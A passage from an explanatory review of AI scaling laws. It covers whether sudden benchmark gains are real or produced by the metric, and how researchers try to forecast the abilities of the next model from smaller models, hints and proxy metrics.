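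Researchers may not see a scaling law unless they tune their models carefully. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying settings chosen before training, such as how much each step adjusts the model. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256, which extended to a model of 268 million parameters. The smooth curve therefore describes the best achievable training at each size. A developer who trains badly and then fixes the mistake will see a jump unrelated to scale.

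Lourie and colleagues also found that independent samples of runs gave very different estimates of the floor. In an invented example, one curve has no floor, 4·C^(−0.05), and another has a floor of 1.7, 1.7 + 2.3·C^(−0.096). Between 1 and 100 units of compute, they never differ by more than about 0.6%, so ordinary noise could hide the difference, but at a million units the forecasts are 2.0 and 2.3. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty grows with logarithmic distance from the pilot runs, and that a change in the data or the training method can alter the curve itself. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated as far as the one in this example. It succeeded, but small errors in the pilot runs could have made it wrong.

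### When next-token loss is no longer the target

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning after initial training on text. The model attempts a problem, a program typically checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers plot the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) instead of next-token loss. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten.

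Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness. For Khatri and colleagues' largest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This is a good result, but it extrapolates compute by only a factor of two, compared with 10,000 for the GPT-4 forecast. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

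The curve can also be steep. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a model has made 10% of its total gain from those problems at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid, so a ninefold increase in compute produces 80% of the gain. A company that raises reinforcement-learning compute tenfold between two releases could therefore get most of the gain in one step, and its customers would see only the performance before and after.

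The performance ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot, so developers who compare methods only at small scale may choose the wrong one.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation on tasks unlike the training problems. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming, then predicted scores at nearly twice the compute used for the fit. The forecasts held up well in mathematics but were unreliable in coding and planning. Over the range of the fit, an S-shaped curve and a straight line in log compute were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond that range, the model trained only on mathematics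 stayed closer to the straight line while the other levelled off, a difference that could not have been predicted from the earlier data.

People can also spend more computation when they use a model, by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the 14-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues used solved 3.8% of problems with one attempt and 34% with 1,024, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised these figures to 9.9% and 51%. On mathematics benchmarks, the same kind of training more often raised the score for one attempt and lowered the score for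 1,024.

A model's level of ability depends on how people use it, including how many attempts they let it make. The gain from extra attempts is smooth and predictable if the success rate on a single attempt is known, but a user can go from one attempt to a thousand in an afternoon, with no new training run for anyone to forecast. To benefit, the user needs a way to recognise the right answer, which is easier for a proof or a program than for a business plan.

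### What a smooth curve implies about sudden arrival

The loss results are good evidence against one form of sudden arrival, in which a network's general ability to predict text jumps as the network gets bigger. None of these studies found such a jump from scale alone. The results also support Christiano's claim that slightly worse versions of a system are possible, since every point on the curve is a model that somebody could train.

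Scaling curves plot loss against compute rather than time, and developers choose how far to move along the curve with each model. If one company releases a model after every threefold increase in compute and another waits for a hundredfold increase, the second company's progress can look much more abrupt even though both are on the same curve. With the Chinchilla exponent, each release reduces the loss above the floor by about 16% for the first company and by about half for the second. Accurate forecasting makes the larger step less risky commercially, because a developer can skip the models in between. A pilot model trained with a ten-thousandth of the final model's compute is enough to predict loss, but it is probably too weak to show how the final model will misbehave. Good extrapolation might even be a disadvantage for learning safety by trial and error, because it lets developers skip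 the intermediate models they could have learned from.

New methods also shift the curve. By my reading of the Chinchilla formula, a model with a good balance of size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with roughly a quarter of the compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods double what a unit of compute can achieve every 8.8 months, with a range from 4.2 to 18.7. At that rate, the rebalancing equaled about a year and a half of ordinary progress in methods, which makes it a modest discontinuity at most. It still surprised competitive forecasters, who had expected the best score on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher had scored 60.0%, and Chinchilla scored 67.6% more than a year before that date.

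Later methods have improved some abilities more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate the best score developers can reach with a given amount of initial training compute. Estimates from earlier models held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable score in mathematics kept rising.

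The hardest step is inferring ability from loss. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the crucial step of a calculation, and that a model goes from giving the right step a probability of 10% to giving it 99%. Its loss on that token falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023. A forecast as accurate as Marin's, with an error of 0.2%, would be off by 0.004 on a loss of about 2, which is about 17 times larger than that fall. A model could therefore acquire a skill, including a dangerous one, while its loss still matched the forecast.

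Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared loss to total economic growth, which is smooth but doesn't show which technologies produced it. OpenAI likewise reported that it could predict GPT-4's loss but that some of the model's abilities remained hard to predict. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. The rise in points looks much less dramatic, from 213 to 298 out of 400, but most human candidates score in that range, so the percentile rose sharply.

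## Are sudden benchmark gains real or produced by the metric?

GPT-4's bar exam result was a moderate improvement in points but a leap in percentiles. Since 2022 researchers have debated a similar question about what they call emergent abilities. On many benchmarks, the models in a family score no better than guessing as they get bigger, until one does far better. If the ability itself arrives that suddenly, people may have no weaker version to learn from. The scoring could instead create the jump, which would mean that weaker versions existed and people failed to notice them.

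### "Breakthrough" tasks

Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 language-model tasks whose contributors described the sudden gains as breakthroughs. Wei, Tay and colleagues popularized the term "emergent abilities" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' scores.

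In one BIG-bench task, models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² operations. The next smaller GPT-3 model had used about half that much compute. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, needed about 10²³ operations for the same task. Scores for unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian followed a similar pattern.

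Even experts misjudged some of these cases. GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed without the redesign they had proposed, using about eight times the compute. Some techniques also began to work only at a certain scale. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem helped only when the model had been trained with more than roughly 10²³ operations.

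To find out how common such jumps were, two members of Wei and colleagues' team sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand:

| Pattern as models grow | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| Near chance, then a jump with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Near chance, then a jump with PaLM | 42 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Anything else, such as noisy results or no link to size | 40 |

Performance jumped on about a third of the tasks. No type of task clearly stood out, and arithmetic, the source of the best-known examples, had a relatively low share of jumps. Sorting the tasks also took some judgement. For example, a task about the periodic table is on the smooth list, but critics of emergence later used a BIG-bench graph of it as an example of a published jump. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 137 examples from all sources, but 51 are tasks within MMLU,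 so the total depends on how finely each benchmark is divided.

The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed either. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Researchers first found that training models to follow instructions worked only at 68 billion parameters or more, but others soon made it work at 11 billion. So a finding that models below a certain size lack a dangerous ability can become outdated even if nobody builds a bigger model.

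### How exact scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, three Stanford researchers proposed that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If the answer has L tokens, the errors are independent and only a perfect answer scores, the chance of scoring is about

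p × p × … × p = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

On a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% reduces the average number of wrong tokens from five to two but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 80% to 99% removes fewer than two more errors but adds about 80 points. A plot of exact-match scores therefore shows a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, even when the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

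Small tests make the flat stretch look even flatter. At 50% accuracy per token, the model gets one answer in 1,024 completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has about a 91% chance of scoring zero, and its developers could easily conclude that it has no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent. Suppose a model has learned a procedure that works on half the questions and gets every token wrong on the others. Its chance of getting a token right is still 50%, but its exact score is also 50%, instead of the 0.1% expected if errors were independent. Addition has procedures of this kind, such as carrying digits.

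The formula also doesn't explain all of the steepness. If ℓ is the loss per token of the answer, then p = e^(−ℓ), and the exact score is e^(−Lℓ). For that score to rise from 1% to 30%, ℓ must fall by a factor of about 3.8, regardless of the answer's length. If ℓ fell as slowly as the reducible part of the loss does in the Chinchilla formula, with an exponent of 0.154, this would take about 6,000 times the compute, but the compute of neighbouring GPT-3 models differs by a factor of 14 at most. So either the loss on arithmetic answers falls much faster than the loss on ordinary text, or the errors are far from independent. In both cases, the underlying change was already fairly quick, and exact scoring exaggerates it.

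### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly for answers four or five digits long. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved steadily with model size. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models gave exact answers at a rate above chance. As predicted, exact accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer.

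This is good evidence that the small models had some ability. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because the curve has only four points. The largest model is 26 times the size of the second largest, and an abrupt change could have occurred between them.

For its second test, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined which BIG-bench metrics produced jumps. BIG-bench's formula for measuring a jump takes the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a family of models and divides it by the square root of the median squared step from one size to the next. (The result is negative if the highest score comes before the lowest.) Five models that score 2, 3, 2, 3 and 40, from smallest to largest, get a result of 38, while five that climb from 2 to 40 in equal steps get 4. By this formula, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any possible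 emergence. In the examples that Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% of the jumps occurred under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, the second of which gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

The 92% should be compared with how often BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, since widely used metrics would account for most of the jumps even if they didn't cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways. They also found that LaMDA's jumps in multiple-choice grade disappeared when they rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers.

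In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got similar results with a classifier of handwritten characters by giving it credit only when it labelled several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that this explains the jumps reported in language models.

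Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps could be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which allows roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper says a million). Some of these would show a jump by luck. They concluded that some of the published emergent abilities "appear to be mirages", but did not rule out that language models can have emergent abilities.

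### Does the smooth metric measure the same ability?

In their original paper, Wei and colleagues found that on six emergent tasks, loss on the correct answer improved even in models whose scores were still at chance. This supports the view that the metric produces the sudden gains. But on the three tasks that were multiple-choice, the probabilities of the right and wrong options changed together over a wide range of scales and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. So the early improvement in loss on these tasks didn't reflect any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones.

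The Brier score can mislead in the same way. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that assigns 25% to each option gets 0.75. Neither model's probabilities help identify the correct option, and the second scores better only because it is less confident. Lower confidence could also explain some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores.

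On three tasks where models write out an answer, Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words, and the jumps remained. These metrics may still have produced the jumps, because Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that two of them, BLEU and ROUGE, also change sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that a sudden change can remain under a better metric, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared test scores with loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other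 four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues repeated the exam analysis with two continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the right option stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability. Loss fell smoothly throughout, but for a long stretch this did not help the models answer these questions.

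Scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bent at the threshold rather than leaping. Du and colleagues tested continuous metrics on the exams but not on the maths problems. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, and they warn that larger models may not have further thresholds of this kind.

Another explanation is that many emergent abilities are really one ability, learning from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses this as a separate criticism from the one about metrics. This explanation would account for unrelated tasks improving together, but it doesn't fit Du and colleagues' results very well. Scores on one of their reading tests improved smoothly, even though it used multiple-choice questions with worked examples, as the exams did. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams were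 harder.

### When only the exact answer is useful

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under another metric but argues that they can still be important. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so an answer of 37 is no use, and any scheme for giving it partial credit is arbitrary. Counting wrong digits, for example, treats 37 and 98 as equally good.

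Wei also argued that a smooth metric would be very valuable if people could use it to predict when exact scores will rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. In the 2022 study, loss improved in small models, but this did not show when large models would succeed. On one task, writing out words from phonetic symbols, even the loss had a large kink. In reply to people who attributed the sudden gains to the logarithmic axis on most of these graphs, Wei noted that GPT-3's arithmetic scores still rise suddenly between 7 and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis.

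The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. If jumps vary with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, an athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears it about 2% of the time, and one who averages 110 centimetres clears it about 98% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a model has a continuous hidden score and the benchmark measures only how often that score exceeds a threshold.

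Everyone knows what to measure when someone jumps a hurdle, but Barak points out that people often don't know how to divide a reasoning task, where one wrong step can ruin the rest, into simpler parts until somebody has solved it. This would help explain why OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss but not all of its abilities.

### Abrupt changes during training

Other studies follow one small network through training, which lets researchers measure it far more often. The best-known effect is grokking, which Power and colleagues found in networks learning arithmetic-like rules. A network first memorises its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it becomes nearly perfect on new ones.

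Windows on Theory describes a similar case from Barak and several colleagues, who studied networks that had to find which few inputs determined the answer. Error and loss both fell abruptly, so a continuous metric would not have removed the jump. But the network's weights on the relevant inputs had been growing gradually all along. Neel Nanda and colleagues also found gradual measures of progress in a grokking network, using mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as studying a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. In both cases the change had an early sign, but the researchers had to know how the finished network would solve the problem before they could look for it.

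Induction heads are a comparable case in language models. They are small mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form within a short period early in training. During the same period, models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve has a visible bump. Theorists are still working on why such mechanisms form suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), for instance, develops a theory for copy heads, which copy tokens from earlier in the text.

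Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in a model of only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it one character at a time on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, five times with different random starts, and had it write text at intervals. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text), several statistics of the words it produced changed together, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

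I don't think Hong and Hong are right that so many measures changing at once rules out a metric artifact. They count a word as correct only if it appears in the original text, which is again all-or-nothing scoring. A three-letter word needs three correct characters in a row, so a steady improvement in character accuracy would make longer words appear late and then spread quickly. The change also wasn't very sudden, since the number of different correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400 of a run of about 600.

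The small cases show that smooth training can reorganise a network abruptly, but it is hard to say how much this applies to large models. Small networks usually train repeatedly on one narrow set of examples, while a large language model learns from a huge variety of text. It may acquire thousands of separate skills, each quite suddenly and at a different time. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues, that networks learn language in discrete pieces. With enough pieces, the total loss could fall smoothly even if the network learned each one abruptly. This would reconcile most of the evidence, though Schaeffer and colleagues regard it as an open question. There is still little evidence from larger models. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports observations consistent with phase transitions, but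 from too few models for a definite conclusion.

### The same recipe with different luck

Nearly all published graphs show one model at each size. A model's abilities depend partly on its random seed, the number that determines its starting values and the order of its training examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained many times with different seeds on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, most models did either well or badly, with few in between. The researchers could make the same task look smooth or emergent by choosing which seeds to plot.

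Averaging scores over random seeds can hide a split between models that have an ability and models that lack it. Suppose that successful models score 95% and unsuccessful ones 5%, and that the share of successful models rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% as model size increases. The average scores are then 14%, 32%, 50%, 68% and 86%, which form a straight line even though every model scores either 95% or 5%. The average rises steadily because larger models are more likely to have the ability.

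Developers of frontier models can't afford to train each size many times. If large models behave like these small ones, finding that one model lacks an ability is weak evidence that another model of the same size will lack it. Nobody has checked this at the frontier, and luck may matter less to whether a large model learns a skill if it sees many examples.

### Would a measurement artifact make advanced AI foreseeable?

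Whether the change inside a model is abrupt is a separate question from whether an ability becomes useful or dangerous abruptly. The change inside the model was probably fairly gradual for GPT-3's arithmetic, while on the exams Du and colleagues studied there was a real threshold followed by a gradual climb. How abruptly an ability becomes useful or dangerous depends mostly on the task. A mediocre spam message still does some harm. But if breaking into a computer network takes 20 steps in a row, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

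Extra attempts can produce the same jump without new training. If a model has a 90% chance of completing a step, and can detect a failure and retry once with the same independent chance of success, its success rate on that step rises to 99%.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly had measurable precursors. But a precursor helps only those who choose the right measure beforehand, apply it to smaller models and know how it relates to the ability they care about. So even if emergence is an artifact of the metric and abilities grow predictably, it doesn't follow that everyone will see advanced AI coming, as some people have concluded. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly rescored existing results, but researchers have since developed methods for using precursors to predict abilities in advance.

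A good forecast of the smooth quantity can still leave a lot of doubt about the ability. Suppose researchers predict that the next model will get each step of a 50-step task right 97% of the time, give or take two points. The model's chance of completing the task would be 22%, but it could be as low as 8% or as high as 61%. Researchers also can't make this kind of forecast for an ability that no one has thought to test.

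Even if emergence is real, developers can still get some warning. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a partly trained large model did about as well as a smaller model with the same loss, so a developer who skips the intermediate sizes still passes through weaker versions during training. Du and colleagues saved a copy of the model about every 43 billion tokens, and tests of those copies showed the exam scores starting to rise above chance. Such copies don't reveal abilities that come from later training or new tools. But a company that tested them before finishing the run would have some weaker systems to learn from, even for abilities that look sudden when it compares only its released models.

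## Can the abilities of the next model be forecast?

Testing saved copies of a model during training gives a developer some warning of new abilities, but a forecast could give that warning months earlier, before anyone has paid for the run. A developer who expects the next model to be able to break into computer networks can prepare tests for that ability, decide who gets access and try safeguards on the current model. If nobody expects the ability or tests for it, the developer may not learn of it until someone has used it in an attack.

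Forecasts could also save time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that studies of how much a model helps people do harm can take months, while frontier models change from week to week. It proposes estimating this effect from a new model's benchmark scores and repeating the human study only for spot checks or when the estimate passes a set threshold.

By late 2026 researchers could estimate the next model's overall test scores fairly well, and they could sometimes forecast a particular ability that small models hardly showed. They had no comparable method for forecasting abilities that nobody had thought to test.

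### The general level of scores

Zhang and colleagues estimated attainable scores from initial training compute, defining an attainable score as one that only the best 2% of finished models exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, this score is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition maths and 42% on graduate-level science questions. To test how long such estimates last, they fitted a curve to the models from one period, usually three months, and checked it against models from the next. On the four benchmarks where the estimates held, the share of later models scoring below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

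This test barely penalises curves that are too high. No more than 100% of models can lie below a curve, so even one drawn far too high would miss by only two percentage points. A second measure, which does penalise such curves, stayed stable on the same four benchmarks. But Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only over amounts of compute that both covered, so their results show that the estimates stay useful for a while, not how well they extend to larger models.

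The idea of pooling models from many developers is older. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had to deal with the fact that some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many public models on standard benchmarks. They used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks.
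2. Compress each model's eight scores into three numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible. The three kept about 97% of it, and the first, which is roughly general ability, kept nearly 80% on its own.
3. Among the weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve from these numbers to the score on some other task.
4. Use the curve to predict how stronger models do on that task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The curves predicted performance well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They also held for 20 models released after the researchers had registered their predictions.

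However, the curve takes the stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks as input, so somebody must already have trained that model. Ruan and colleagues mostly tested how well one ability can be inferred from others. To forecast an untrained model, a developer would first have to predict the three numbers from compute. This is feasible within one family of models, where the numbers rise fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in compute.

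### From loss to a score on one task

Developers can forecast a model's loss, so an obvious plan is to convert that forecast into a score. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. Their check supported this for two network designs on several easy tasks. Their loss forecasts extended to about 60 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, assuming that training data grows in proportion to model size. Making smaller adjustments to the network towards the end of each training run reduced the squared error by 98%.

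The link between loss and ability no longer holds when the data changes. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend small experiments for comparing network designs, but are much less hopeful about using them to choose data. This seriously limits forecasts of frontier models, because developers often change the data from one model to the next.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes a way to forecast a model's benchmark accuracy in two steps. Researchers train a "ladder" of small models and use the results to fit two curves. The first predicts the loss on a benchmark's answers from model size and amount of training data, and the second predicts accuracy from that loss. To forecast a larger model's accuracy, they put its planned size and data into the first curve, then put the predicted loss into the second. The paper applied this to models with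 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the whole ladder used 1% of their compute.

As with the 50-step task, a small error in the first forecast can become a large one in the score, and the second curve adds its own errors. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fitting the logarithm of accuracy directly to compute. Its forecasts extrapolated better than two-step ones for models of up to 17 billion parameters, with a fixed ratio of data to model size.

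*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with multiple-choice tests. All three researchers who had suggested that emergence might be a mirage worked on the paper. The loss on the right answer depends only on that answer's probability, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. For example, a model might give the right option a probability of 2% and each wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It would get the question right. A larger model might give the right option 10% and one wrong option 12%. Its loss on the right answer would be lower, at 2.3 instead of 3.9, but it would get the question wrong.

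Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the choice of metric affects the correlation between score and compute on each question in a set of school science problems. When they used the logarithm of the right answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Only about 40% of questions passed that level when they used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, and fewer did when they used accuracy. The Brier score, which had smoothed some jumps in their earlier work, didn't restore the correlation. They suggest also forecasting the probability of each wrong option, but those probabilities can differ by several orders of magnitude between models that give the right answer the same probability.

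Forecasts from loss often fail in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found a predictable trend on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse with scale, changed direction or showed no trend. Apparently minor choices also affected the results. On one question-answering test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. A common-sense test showed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments and an irregular one in another's, which used a different number of answer options.

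The 39% includes only tasks whose scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A smooth S-shaped rise could count as a failure, so the figure isn't a success rate for forecasting in general. But a developer looking at three or four small models often can't tell which pattern a task will follow.

Gadre and colleagues found that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than scores on single tasks do. This is partly because independent errors tend to cancel out. If forecasts for 50 tasks each miss by 7 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average misses by only about 1 point. But an average score can hide a new skill, just as average loss can. If a model's score on one of the 50 tasks rises from 5% to 80%, that adds only 1.5 points to the average.

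### Abilities that small models hardly show

A plain score is least useful when all the small models score close to zero, because a flat line gives no sign of when it will rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the models hints. In one version, the prompt includes a worked solution with some of its words hidden. The researchers tried this on grade-school maths problems with Delphi, the family of models whose loss Marin had forecast. Without hints, the Delphi models stayed near zero until training compute reached about 10²² operations. With half the words visible, models trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

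van Adrichem and colleagues then fit a single formula to the scores at every model size and every level of help:

accuracy = the larger of F and L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and H is the amount of help. F is the floor for the weakest models, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. Compute and help are added together in z, so a given amount of help raises z as much as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, showing half the solution would add 3 to z, as much as multiplying compute by about 32. To forecast a larger model's real score, the researchers enter its compute and set H to zero.

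In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) show a model an expert's solution instead of asking it to solve the problem. At each token, they record how highly the model ranked the expert's next token and how confident its prediction was. A model that can't yet finish a problem may still rank the right next step highly. The researchers combine these measurements in 80 ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. They chose combinations using other tasks, then used them to rank 18 models of up to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on web text.

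An earlier approach was to train small models on the task itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model by training them a little further on example problems. The fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than untuned models, so the ability appeared in weaker models, and using more examples raised that loss further. The researchers fitted a curve to the relationship between this loss and the number of examples, then extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which an untuned model should start to succeed.

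| Study | Fitted on | Forecast | Compute gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ operations | Maths score of a model trained with 10²³ | 1,000 times | Within 3 points (13 without hints) |
| Patel and colleagues | Early copies of OLMo-3-7B | Its final scores on ten multiple-choice tests | About 18 times | 2.4 points on average (5.9 using loss) |
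| Snell and colleagues | Copies of a 3-billion-parameter model | Loss at which larger models beat chance, on four tasks | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Within 0.1 of loss |

The gap between fitted and forecast models has grown much wider since 2024. Snell and colleagues noted that OpenAI had forecast abilities across a thousandfold gap, but only abilities that small models already showed. The hinted forecast spans the same gap for an ability that was barely detectable. The older result is less precise than it looks. By the Chinchilla formula, quadrupling the compute of a model with a loss of 2.2 lowers the loss by about 0.1, so an error at the edge of the allowed range could cancel the whole fourfold lead. Snell and colleagues also forecast that LLaMA 2 models would start solving a set of hard programming problems at around 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check this because the largest model in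 the series had 70 billion.

The thousandfold forecast used the most demanding kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the weaker one writes. It also relied on repeated runs. The forecasts for Delphi missed by 3.3 points on average with several random seeds at most sizes, but by 10.2 with one seed at each size. Across five combinations of model family and benchmark, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Some of that improvement reflects how inaccurate the ordinary method can be with so little data. From two small models, it predicted almost 100% on a maths competition for a model that scored 12%.

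For safety, the choice of test cases matters more. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main results any family in which no model ever solved a problem without hints. Their error figures are therefore little help in judging the risk of false alarms, where results with hints point to an ability that never arrives. Patel and colleagues' forecasts of final scores come from a single training run and ten fairly easy tests, and loss or compute alone did better on five of those tests.

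### What happens after the main training run

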